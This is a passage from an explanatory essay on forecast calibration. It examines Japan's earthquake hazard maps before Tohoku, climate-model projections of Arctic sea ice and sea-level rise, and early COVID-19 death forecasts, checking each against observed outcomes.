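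The analyst then estimates how often each fault produces earthquakes of each size. Wyss (2012) describes the usual assumption that for every ten earthquakes of one magnitude there is one a full unit larger, which lets analysts estimate the rate of large earthquakes, up to the maximum, from the rate of small, frequent ones. A ground-shaking model then gives the chance that an earthquake of a given size and distance will shake the place harder than a chosen level. The analyst multiplies that chance by the earthquake's yearly rate to get its contribution to the yearly rate of shaking above that level.

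The table shows the calculation for one town, with invented figures.

| Earthquake | Yearly chance of moderate shaking | Yearly chance of severe shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7.5, once in 40 years | 20% of 1 in 40 = 1 in 200 | 0.1% of 1 in 40 = 1 in 40,000 |
| Magnitude 9, once in 500 years | 90% of 1 in 500 = 1 in 560 | 30% of 1 in 500 = 1 in 1,700 |
| Both | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,600 |

An analyst who left out the magnitude 9 earthquake would underestimate the rate of moderate shaking by about a quarter, but the rate of severe shaking by a factor of 25.

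### What the limit ruled out

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) reports that the official assessment gave a 99 percent probability of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, in the middle of the Tohoku coast. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) gives the official maximum for the area as about 7.7, although a 2008 government evaluation allowed up to 8.2 in parts of the northeast. The 99 percent figure was the probability of an ordinary earthquake and had no bearing on how large an earthquake could be.

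Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and the energy released increases by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, for each unit. From 7.5 to 9.0 the factor is

10^(1.5 × 1.5) = 10^2.25 ≈ 180

which is close to the figure of about 150 that Stein and colleagues give. Even a magnitude 8.2 earthquake would have released only about a sixteenth of the energy of a 9.0.

Setting a maximum magnitude in a hazard model gives every larger earthquake a probability of zero. Weighting several competing models doesn't help if they all have a maximum of 8.2. Updating with Bayes' theorem doesn't help either, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

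Kagan and Jackson dislike the term "maximum magnitude" because no scientific evidence shows that it is a true maximum. They instead use a "corner magnitude", around which large earthquakes start to become much rarer than the rule for smaller ones implies, though never impossible. In their 2012 companion paper, *Long- and short-term earthquake forecasts during the Tohoku sequence*, they counted 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in the Tohoku area from 1977 through 2010. If earthquakes become about nine times rarer with each unit of magnitude, that count implies one of magnitude 9 or more every 340 years, ignoring the corner magnitude. The table applies their formula to several possible corner magnitudes.

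| Corner magnitude | Average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more | Chance of one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | effectively infinite | effectively zero |
| 8.7 | 5,700 years | 0.5% |
| 9.3 | 490 years | 6% |
| 9.6 | 390 years | 7% |

A gradual limit on magnitude gives almost the same estimate as a sharp one if the corner magnitude is wrong. Allowing for uncertainty about the corner magnitude changes the estimate much more. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the corner magnitude was 7.8, and gave a 10 percent chance to 9.3, would have put the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake within 30 years at about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 170.

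### Why seismologists set the limit so low

Seismologists had a short record to work from. They have had seismometers since the 1880s, but the instruments could not reliably measure a magnitude 9 earthquake until about 1950. Fewer than one such earthquake happens per decade worldwide, so most trenches had no example on record.

A theory suggested that this absence was not a coincidence. In 1980, Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes at different subduction zones, the boundaries where one plate slides beneath another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 50 millimeters a year. The pattern was plausible because a young plate is warmer and more buoyant, so it might press harder against the plate above. The sinking plate at Tohoku is old, so the pattern implied a maximum magnitude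 of 8.2 to 8.35 there.

Mapmakers also assumed that the trench's segments would not break together. This reflected a wider view that each stretch of fault produces its own characteristic earthquake at fairly regular intervals. The US Geological Survey based a forecast on this view for Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The agency was 95 percent confident that the next one would strike within five years of 1988, but it struck in 2004. If the forecast assumed a bell curve, the earthquake was more than six standard deviations late.

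Known earthquakes accounted for only part of the plates' movement, so seismologists also assumed that the rest came from the plates sliding past each other without earthquakes. On the Kurile Trench, just to the north, recorded earthquakes explained about a third of the movement. Geologists then found deposits from ancient tsunamis there, which showed that much larger earthquakes had accounted for much of the rest. Satellite measurements off Tohoku also showed strain building between the plates faster than this kind of sliding would allow. Stein and colleagues report that the mapmakers had not taken these findings into account by 2011.

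### The case against a limit

The theory had already failed in December 2004, when an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 to 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the 1980 pattern implied a maximum of about 8. Four years before Tohoku, *The Next Great Earthquake* (McCaffrey, 2007) argued that historical records were too short to rule out magnitude 9 earthquakes elsewhere. An earthquake of that size uses up about 20 meters of plate movement. Plates converge at 2 to 10 centimeters a year, so such earthquakes should recur every 200 to 1,000 years at a given place, or less often if smaller earthquakes and quiet sliding account for some of the movement. In most places, reliable records go back only a century.

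If a trench produces a giant earthquake every 500 years on average, and the earthquakes are independent, the chance of a century without one is 82 percent. A quiet century is therefore very weak evidence that a trench can't produce a giant earthquake, much as 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence about the risk of the 25th. McCaffrey also found that the number of giant earthquakes worldwide in a century, five, was within one of the number expected from plate speeds alone. He concluded that every subduction zone was "potentially locked, loaded, and dangerous." In 2008 he estimated that Japan could have a magnitude 9.0 earthquake about every 530 years.

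After the disaster, Kagan and Jackson showed that the local earthquake record had been misleading. The largest earthquake in their Tohoku data before 2011 was magnitude 7.68, and a statistical fit to those data put the corner magnitude at 7.8. Adding the 2011 earthquake raised it to 10.97. Their preferred method estimates how large earthquakes must be to account for the movement of the plates, and it gave 9.3 with or without the 2011 earthquake. A statistical fit to the pre-2011 data for the whole zone from Japan to Kamchatka gave a best estimate of 8.7, with a lower limit of 8.2 and no upper limit.

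Their preferred method was less certain than the steady estimate of 9.3 suggests. Kagan's own 1997 estimate for subduction zones was 8.5 to 8.7, give or take 0.3, while a 2004 estimate with different assumptions was about 9.6. Doubling or halving an input such as the width of the fault changes the estimate by about 0.6. Nobody could have calculated a precise maximum magnitude for Tohoku before 2011, but the data did not justify capping it at 8.2.

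Researchers also disagree about how often these earthquakes occur. Kagan and Jackson estimate once every 300 to 400 years. The last widely accepted candidate before 2011 was the Jogan earthquake of 869, and if the average interval were 350 years, the chance of a 1,142-year gap would be only about 4 percent. But they point out that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011, which would shorten the gap to 400 years. Other researchers favor an interval of 500 to 1,000 years, but even an average of one every 1,000 years means a 3 percent chance in any 30-year period.

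Some trenches may still be safer than others. *The occurrence and hazards of great subduction zone earthquakes*, a 2022 review, states that later earthquakes have dispelled the idea that plate age and speed determine which zones can produce the largest ones. But *Subduction zone geometry* (2016), from France's national research center, describes a study that found that giant earthquakes mostly occur where the sinking plate is flattest, which includes Japan.

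### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

Planners estimated the largest tsunami in a similar way, so a limit on magnitude also limited the height of the wave. Stein and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the highest point a tsunami reaches on land is about twice the distance the fault slips. Slip roughly triples with each unit of magnitude, so going from 7.7 to 9.1 multiplies both the slip and the tsunami's height by about five, though the shape of the coast also matters. In 2011 the tsunami went over sea walls 10 meters high.

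The nuclear plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had assumed a wave of only about 6 meters. In 2008 its engineers calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima like one that struck farther north in 1896, of roughly magnitude 8.2, would produce a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the plant. The government's earthquake committee had said in 2002 that such an earthquake was possible anywhere along the trench. The company asked a civil engineering society to study the question, but had not raised its defenses when a wave of about that height arrived. The low magnitude limit therefore only partly explains the nuclear accident, because the company had already calculated that an earthquake smaller than magnitude 9 would flood the plant.

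There was also physical evidence of large waves. In 2001, Koji Minoura and colleagues described deposits left by the Jogan tsunami of 869 and suggested that the coast may have had three such tsunamis in 3,000 years. Old stone tablets in some villages warned people not to build below a certain point. But Minoura's team estimated the Jogan earthquake at magnitude 8.3. A mapmaker who accepted that estimate would have raised the limit slightly and still excluded an earthquake as large as Tohoku. Anyone deciding how high to build a wall, however, could have used the deposits directly.

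Japan now designs its sea walls for a smaller tsunami than the largest it considers possible. Stein and colleagues report that the new walls are to be about 12 meters high, enough for the largest tsunami expected every 200 to 300 years, and that Japan will rely on land-use rules and evacuation for anything larger.

### Can one earthquake refute a hazard map?

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in 2011 that the Japanese government should discard the map and the methods behind it. Every earthquake since 1979 that had killed ten or more people in Japan had struck a place the map rated as relatively safe, while the map showed the highest risk around the Nankai Trough in the south. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it tests a 2010 map against earlier earthquakes, and a model that treats quiet faults as overdue will tend to assign lower risk to faults that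 ruptured recently.

In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) defended the method. They wrote that its critics had confused observations of earthquakes with calculations of ground shaking, and that discarding the method would have serious consequences for engineering.

Stein and colleagues concede that a surprising earthquake doesn't necessarily prove a probabilistic map wrong. The Japanese map gave less than a 0.1 percent chance, over 30 years, of shaking as strong as the 2011 earthquake produced. The shaking came within two years, and the chance of that at any one place was less than 1 in 15,000 at the map's rate. But the map covers a whole country, and shaking that is very unlikely at each place is much more likely to happen somewhere.

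The failure of the shaking forecast could have been bad luck, because the map gave the shaking that occurred a small chance. But the maximum magnitude was wrong, since a single larger earthquake is enough to refute it. Neither failure shows that the method of combining earthquake rates with shaking models is wrong, because the same calculation with a higher maximum would have produced a higher hazard. The critics' better argument is that the results depend on inputs such as the maximum magnitude, which mapmakers have to choose with little data.

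### Testing maps against recorded shaking

Hazard maps have underestimated other earthquakes too. Stein and Friedrich (2014) note that the 2010 Haiti earthquake struck a fault that mapmakers had rated as low hazard in 2001, and that a 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, caused much stronger shaking than the map predicted for the next 10,000 years. Vladimir Kossobokov and Anastasia Nekrasova examined large earthquakes worldwide that struck after a global hazard map was published in 1999, and found that the shaking was often significantly stronger than the map predicted.

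That test is biased against the map, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes only places where a large earthquake happened. Suppose a map gives each of 1,000 towns a level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If the map is right, about 100 towns should have stronger shaking than their level in that time. A researcher who checked only towns near large earthquakes would find mostly those 100 and conclude that the map's levels were far too low.

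A fairer test would be to choose the towns in advance and count how many have shaking above their mapped level. This is a coverage test like those for experts' ranges. One large earthquake can cause dozens of misses at once, like the wave of influenza in the hospital example. Kagan and Jackson add that measurements of shaking are scarce in thinly populated areas, and that a failure may come from either the earthquake rates or the shaking model. *Metrics, Bayes, and BOGSAT* (Stein, Brooks and Spencer, 2015) reported that seismologists had no agreed way to judge a map's performance. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) objected that governments and industry had relied on the method for almost 50 years without validating it.

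Seismologists have compared hazard maps with long historical records of shaking in places including California, Japan and Italy, and the maps have tended to predict more shaking than people recorded. Some of the difference may come from converting old descriptions of damage into measurements of ground motion, or from incomplete records. But a map can overestimate the shaking at most places and still leave out the largest earthquakes. Raising all its values would make the overestimates worse, and the earthquakes excluded from the model would still have a probability of zero.

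## Did ice loss go beyond the ranges that climate projections gave?

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a range for sea-level rise that left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets. This omission removed some of the worst outcomes from the range, as a maximum magnitude does on a hazard map, but the IPCC stated it next to the figures. In the same year, researchers reported that Arctic sea ice was shrinking faster than in nearly all climate model simulations. Both cases seemed to show that projections understated ice loss, though later evidence supports this better for ice sheets than for sea ice.

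### What the spread of climate models measures

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Research centers often run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences can grow into warmer or cooler decades. A set of runs, from one model or many, is called an ensemble. The spread of its results reflects this natural variability and, if the ensemble includes several models, the differences between them.

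If 5 percent of the runs in an ensemble show more than a certain amount of ice loss, the real chance of that much loss could be well above or below 5 percent. The spread of an ensemble is not a probability range, because the models are not a random sample of all the ways the climate might work. Research centers borrow code and ideas from one another, and every model may lack the same process. The number of runs from each model also depends on how much computing time its center has. In one 2012 comparison, 9 of the 56 runs came from a single model.

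The IPCC calls an outcome "likely" when it judges the probability to be at least 66%. For its 2013 sea-level projections, it took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results and called it only "likely", to allow for uncertainty that the models did not cover. If errors follow a bell curve and the probability is exactly 66%, a 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide as the likely range. Someone who reads a likely range as a 90% range may therefore wrongly conclude that the projection was overconfident.

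### Sea ice in 2007

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its smallest extent each September. In *Arctic sea ice decline*, Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) compared the observed September decline with the decline simulated by the models that the IPCC was using for its 2007 report. They kept the 13 of 18 models whose average September extent for 1953 to 1995 was within 20 percent of the observed figure.

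From 1953 to 2006, the ice shrank by 7.8 percent per decade. The models averaged 2.5 percent, and the fastest run reached 5.4 percent. The mismatch was smaller since 1979, when modern satellite measurements began. Over that period, the ice shrank by 9.1 percent per decade, and the models averaged 4.3 percent. Five of the 29 runs, from two models, showed a decline comparable to the observed one. The National Snow and Ice Data Center, where Stroeve worked, announced the results under the title *Models underestimate loss of Arctic sea ice* and said that the loss was about 30 years ahead of the projections.

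Stroeve and colleagues offered two explanations. The decline might have been a rare natural event, which so few model runs would probably miss. Unusual winds from 1989 to 1995 had pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, leaving thinner ice that melted more easily. Or the models might be biased, responding too weakly to greenhouse gases. In support of this second explanation, the two models that came closest to the satellite record had relatively detailed treatments of sea ice.

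Part of the mismatch came from the observations. For the years before 1979, researchers had to combine ship and aircraft reports with early satellite data. *Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues, 2012) adjusted the older data to match the satellite record, which reduced the estimated decline for 1953–2011 from 9.0 to 6.3 percent per decade. If the adjustment had a similar effect on the period to 2006, the 7.8 percent would fall to about 5.5 percent, almost the same as in the fastest run. The finding that no run matched the longer record therefore depended on data that researchers later revised.

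### The next two generations of models

Research centers produce simulations for the IPCC in rounds, through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The 2007 comparison used the third round, CMIP3, and the next round was CMIP5. From 1979 to 2011, the observed September decline was 0.84 million square kilometers per decade. The CMIP3 models averaged a decline of 0.35 million, and the CMIP5 models averaged 0.50 million, which was closer to the observed rate but still too slow.

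Stroeve and colleagues also tested each run's trend against the observed one at the 90 percent confidence level. The difference was significant for 85 percent of CMIP3 runs and 64 percent of CMIP5 runs. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 10 percent of runs on average. But the test compares every run with the same observed record, so one unusual stretch of Arctic weather could raise both percentages. Six of the 56 CMIP5 runs lost ice faster than the real Arctic did, so the observed trend was within the middle 90 percent of the CMIP5 ensemble.

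The sixth round, CMIP6, did somewhat better. *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6* (2020), by a group of sea-ice researchers called the SIMIP Community, found that the new models' average gave a more realistic loss of ice for a given amount of warming, but many individual models could not reproduce both the observed ice loss and the observed warming.

### After 2012 the loss slowed

Arctic sea ice fell to record lows in 2007 and 2012, and climate projections of its loss seemed too slow. Some researchers responded by predicting an ice-free Arctic summer before 2020. Wieslaw Maslowski and colleagues extrapolated the loss of ice volume and gave a date of 2016, plus or minus three years. The Arctic was not ice-free in any summer from 2013 to 2019, so their prediction was too early and their range was too narrow.

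Mongabay's *No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025* (2025) reported that September sea ice extent was still at least a third below its level at the start of the satellite record, but that the decline had slowed considerably. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) found that September sea ice declined by only 0.29 to 0.35 million square kilometers per decade from 2005 to 2024, depending on the dataset, a trend not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fastest 20-year decline, from 1993 to 2012, was four to five times as large.

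England and colleagues then looked for similar slowdowns in large ensembles from CMIP5 and CMIP6. On average, the models gave a nearly 20 percent chance of a decline as small as the observed one, though individual models ranged from zero to about 40 percent. The researchers concluded that natural variability had probably offset much of the loss caused by greenhouse gases. They could not rule out that human influences missing from the models, or smoke from the growing number of northern forest fires, also contributed.

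The table shows how the verdict changed with the last year of data.

| Last year of data | Period | Observed September decline per decade | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1979–2006 | 9.1% | 17% comparable to the observed decline |
| 2011 | 1979–2011 | 0.84 million km² | 11% faster than observed |
| 2024 | 2005–2024 | 0.29–0.35 million km² | nearly 20% slower than observed |

In 2012, a comparison over the previous 20 years showed the fastest ice loss on record, and it was reasonable to conclude that the models projected too slow a loss. By 2024, a 20-year comparison suggested that most of them projected too fast a loss. A comparison that starts in 1979 changes less, because it includes the fast years whether it ends in 2012 or 2024.

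The shares in the first and last rows are nearly equal, but researchers described the ice loss very differently. One paper's title called it "faster than forecast" when 5 of 29 runs (17 percent) had comparable declines, while the other's called it "consistent with internal climate variability" when nearly 20 percent of runs had declines as small as the observed one. The shares are not fully comparable, because the researchers defined a match differently, and in 2007 the longer record was also evidence against the models. Even so, neither 17 nor 20 percent is strong evidence that an ensemble is too narrow.

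Some support for the natural variability explanation came before the slowdown was obvious. England and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found decades-long pauses in ice loss in simulations of a warming Arctic. They also cite several recent studies that concluded that natural variability contributed at least as much as human influence to the rapid loss of the 2000s. This favors the first of the two explanations that Stroeve's team offered in 2007.

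The choice of end date also matters for Arctic winter sea ice. Its 20-year decline had stopped being statistically significant, but then its extent in February and March fell by 5.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year drop on record for those months. *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) found that adding just two winters, 2025 and 2026, made the 20-year decline significant again. The 30-year trend had remained downward throughout.

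### The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range

Melting sea ice barely affects sea level because it already floats. Sea level rises mainly because seawater expands as it warms and because glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice from land. An ice sheet can lose ice by melting at the surface or by flowing into the ocean. Flow is harder to predict. Warm water can thin the floating ice at the edge of a sheet, which lets the glaciers behind it move faster.

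In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. In the heading above these figures, it noted that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". It said it could not give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise because scientists did not understand these changes well enough. If ice loss from faster flow grew in proportion to warming, it would add 10 to 20 centimeters to the upper ends of the projected ranges, and the IPCC did not rule out larger amounts.

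Readers could easily miss this explanation. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimeters, so the worst case seemed to have fallen to 59 centimeters, and some newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. But the two ranges covered different uncertainties and slightly different periods. The 59 centimeters was the 95th percentile of an incomplete calculation for the highest emissions scenario, so it gave no basis for assuming that a sea wall built to that height had only a 5 percent chance of being too low.

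The IPCC handled its omission better than Japan's mapmakers had, because it acknowledged that what it left out might be large. But its numerical range still encouraged people to use the numbers without the warning, much as readers of the reactor study's summary had missed the study's uncertainties.

### Did sea level go above the projections?

*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) tested the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 projections. Global temperature agreed well with the central estimates, but sea level had risen faster than projected. It rose about 60 percent faster than the central projections, according to Skeptical Science's *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated*. The observed rise was about 3.2 millimeters a year, which implies a central projection of roughly 2.0 millimeters a year.

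An older IPCC projection, from 1996, came closer to the actual sea-level rise. It projected almost 8 centimeters over the next 30 years, or about 2.7 millimeters a year. The actual rise was 9 centimeters, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, on a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. But the projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimeters. Since the total was only about 1 centimeter too low, the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 centimeter. The total was accurate partly by luck, and the errors may not keep offsetting each other as the ice sheets lose more ice.

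*Ice-sheet losses track high-end sea-level rise projections* (Slater, Hogg and Mottram, 2020) compared the ice-sheet projections in the IPCC's 2013 report with satellite measurements. Ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica raised sea level by 12.3 millimeters from 2007 to 2017. The 95th percentile of the projections was 13.7 to 14.1 millimeters, depending on the emissions scenario, so the measured rise was high but inside the range. The table divides the yearly average into its parts.

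| Source of sea-level rise | Observed (mm per year) | Closest projection (mm per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ice flow | 0.46 | 0.47 (median) |
| Antarctic snowfall and surface melting | 0.05 | −0.02 (95th percentile) |
| Greenland ice flow | 0.26 | 0.22 (5th percentile) |
| Greenland snowfall and surface melting | 0.46 | 0.36 (95th percentile) |
| Both ice sheets | 1.23 | 1.39 (95th percentile) |

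Both surface terms exceeded the top of their ranges, but by less than the year-to-year variation in the measurements, so this is weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow. The projections were smooth curves driven by average temperatures and left out short spells of weather like those that caused extreme melting in Greenland. The flow of Antarctic ice, the subject of the 2007 warning, matched the median. This match is only modestly reassuring, because a decade is a short time for an ice sheet, and the process that scientists feared most, a runaway retreat in Antarctica, would mainly affect sea level later.

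The University of Leeds press release *Sea level rise matches worst case scenario* quotes Slater as saying that the melting was "overtaking the climate models". The paper's figures do not support this for total ice loss. The "worst case" was the 95th percentile of a model ensemble, which is far from the worst that could happen. Since the IPCC called the 2013 ranges only "likely", an outcome near the top of one should not be very surprising.

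The 2013 projections also matched observations across most of the ocean. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues filtered out most natural variability and found agreement within the 90% interval for 96% of the ocean's area. Neighboring parts of the ocean rise together, so they are not independent tests, which makes the 96% weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, including melted ice.

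### Asking specialists about the ice sheets

Experts can give probabilities for processes that the models leave out. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) reported a median contribution to sea level rise of 29 centimeters by 2100 and a 95th percentile of 84 centimeters, twice the 42-centimeter top of the range in the IPCC's report of the same year.

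In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and weighted their answers using Cooke's method.

| Warming by 2100 | Median contribution | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

At 5°C of warming, even the experts' median estimate was above 42 centimeters. They had become less certain since 2013, mainly because of ice flow. More research can widen a range when it reveals a process that earlier estimates left out.

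A wider range is not necessarily better. Nobody can check the experts' answers until 2100, and the experts were weighted by their answers to questions that could be checked sooner. They may also have relied too heavily on a recent idea. In 2016, two researchers proposed that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse under their own weight and greatly speed up ice loss. A 2019 reanalysis found that this process was not needed to explain past changes in sea level, and projected that Antarctica would add much less to sea levels without it.

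The IPCC's 2021 report kept uncertain processes of this kind separate from its main projections. It raised those projections and added that sea level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" (RealClimate, 2021). An IPCC chart shows the likely ranges as shaded bands, with a dashed curve for the 83rd percentile of projections that include these processes. Readers can now see how much the main range leaves out, but the IPCC has low confidence in the curve and does not give the probability that such a collapse will begin.

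### Do scientists lean towards cautious claims?

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to understate how serious a change may be, because scientific culture values restraint and a researcher who raises a false alarm can lose credibility. Their cases included predictions of Arctic ozone loss and assessments of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They acknowledged that scientists had sometimes overpredicted changes, but thought this less common.

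If they are right, the projections are biased as well as overconfident, and analysts should move the ranges towards worse outcomes instead of widening them equally on both sides. The 2007 sea-level range fits this account, since the omitted process could only have raised the upper end. But the IPCC also had a technical reason for the omission. According to Slater and colleagues, few models could simulate the relevant processes even in 2013, so an assessor with no social reason for caution might have left them out too.

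The sea-ice record is weaker evidence that projections are too cautious than it was in 2013, when Brysse and colleagues were writing just after the record low of 2012. Ice loss has since slowed, which makes the models look much less cautious, and the forecasts of an ice-free summer before 2020 overestimated the loss. Rahmstorf and colleagues found no similar bias in temperature projections. Some newer models have the opposite fault. England and colleagues found two that warm so strongly in response to greenhouse gases that none of their runs included a slowdown like the observed one.

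## How often did early COVID-19 death projections contain the outcome?

Early in the pandemic, forecast ranges for COVID-19 deaths contained the outcome much less often than their stated probabilities implied. Forecasters could check these ranges within days or months, whereas nobody can check a sea-level range for 2100 yet. The most famous projected death toll of that period came from a scenario, which can't be scored in the same way as a forecast.

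### Imperial College's scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, including how people and governments will respond, while a scenario describes what would happen if they followed a particular policy. On March 16, 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020), a group of epidemiologists in London, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in an unmitigated epidemic", meaning that nobody did anything to slow the virus. Its report, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, also projected deaths under restrictions. Under one set of assumptions, deaths in Great Britain fell from 510,000 with no action to 94,000, 43,000 or 34,000 under three combinations of restrictions. Assuming a more contagious virus raised the no-action total only to 550,000, so the choice of policy affected projected deaths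 far more than uncertainty about how contagious the virus was.

Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the no-action scenario never happened. The United Kingdom recorded 75,346 deaths by the end of the year (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*), but that doesn't show how many people would have died without restrictions. A fairer test would run the model with the policies Britain actually followed and compare the result with the recorded deaths.

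Researchers can also check the model's assumptions. In the same report, the team tried death rates between 0.25 and 1 percent of people infected. That October, the team put the UK rate at 1.18 percent, so by its own later estimate it had not exaggerated how deadly the virus was.

### The first IHME forecasts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published forecasts with a 95% range for each state's deaths on each day of the next four months. White House officials cited the forecasts in late March.

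IHME's first model did not simulate how infection spreads. It fitted a bell curve to each state's daily deaths:

deaths on day t = H × exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²)

H is the number of deaths on the worst day, m is the date of that day, and s sets the width of the curve. The timing of the peak came largely from data on Wuhan, the first city to pass its peak. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, projected deaths had to fall as fast as they rose.

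This shape also made the ranges narrow at distant dates. Suppose an analyst thinks deaths could peak at anywhere from 100 a day, with s at 12 days, to 300 a day, with s at 18 days. Seventy-five days after the peak, the two curves give practically zero and 0.05 deaths a day. The range has almost vanished, although the analyst should be less sure about that date than about any earlier one. A single bell curve also can't produce a long plateau or a second wave, so the model excluded both, much as Japan's hazard maps had excluded a magnitude 9 earthquake. The United States recorded hundreds of deaths a day all summer.

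In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) tested next-day forecasts, which should have been the easiest. The table shows some of their results.

| Date | States inside the 95% range | Deaths below the range | Deaths above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| March 31 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| April 1 | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| April 2 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| April 4 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
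| April 17 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| April 29 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| May 2 | 45% | 47% | 8% |

From March 30 to April 2, reported deaths in between 51 and 76 percent of states fell outside the predicted ranges, compared with the 5 percent expected. Most of the misses were below the range on Monday, March 30, and above it on Tuesday. States often report weekend deaths late, which may explain part of the swing. A range that allows only for uncertainty about the smooth curve will be too narrow for reported counts, which also vary from day to day.

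Newer data didn't make the ranges more accurate. Ranges issued three days before April 1 contained that day's death count in 43 percent of states, compared with only 24 percent for ranges issued one day before.

IHME revised the model several times in April. Coverage improved because the ranges became much wider, but the central predictions were no more accurate. Marchant and colleagues doubted that such wide ranges were much use for planning hospital supplies. A major revision in early May narrowed the ranges again, and coverage fell back to 45 percent, mostly because the new model predicted too many deaths.

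Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, two of the people who ran these tests, also wrote a polemic against COVID-19 forecasting. But a later evaluation co-written by IHME researchers also found IHME's ranges too narrow.

Better-calibrated forecasts came too late to inform the initial state lockdowns. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models of daily deaths in New York State and found that the share of outcomes falling within the predicted range was closest to the intended 95 percent for a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. That model's forecasts began on April 16, eleven days after the last state lockdown.

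### A survey of British experts

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people, asking each for a best estimate and then a 75% range for four quantities. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modelers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, and some had more than one role. The "numerate" group is the quarter of lay people who scored best on a numeracy test.

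| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median estimate | Experts' coverage | Numerate lay people's coverage | All lay people's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

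The experts did much better than the lay people, but on the first three questions their ranges still contained the outcome about half as often as they should have. Part of the problem on deaths was bias, since the outcome was two and a half times the experts' median estimate.

Everyone answered the same four questions, so the misses are not independent. Only the death count was recorded directly. The other three outcomes rely on the Imperial team's estimates of the death rate, and Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing recorded deaths by one of those estimates. The experts were volunteers from social media who probably answered without running a model, so advisers preparing formal forecasts may have done better. Asking for a best estimate first may have narrowed the ranges, although Yaniv and Foster had found that doing so made little difference.

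A group's combined range can be much better than its members' ranges. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports five surveys of American experts between March and May 2020. The researchers averaged the experts' probabilities, and all five resulting 90% ranges contained the 336,802 deaths reported in the US by the end of the year. But all five ranges were for the same outcome, so this is little more than one success. The ranges were also very wide, with lower ends between 6,000 and 118,000 and upper ends between 517,000 and 1.7 million.

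The combined ranges did worse over a much shorter period. Recchia and colleagues report that in mid-March, 18 American modelers gave a combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 for reported cases by March 29, but the actual number was 139,061.

### The US Forecast Hub

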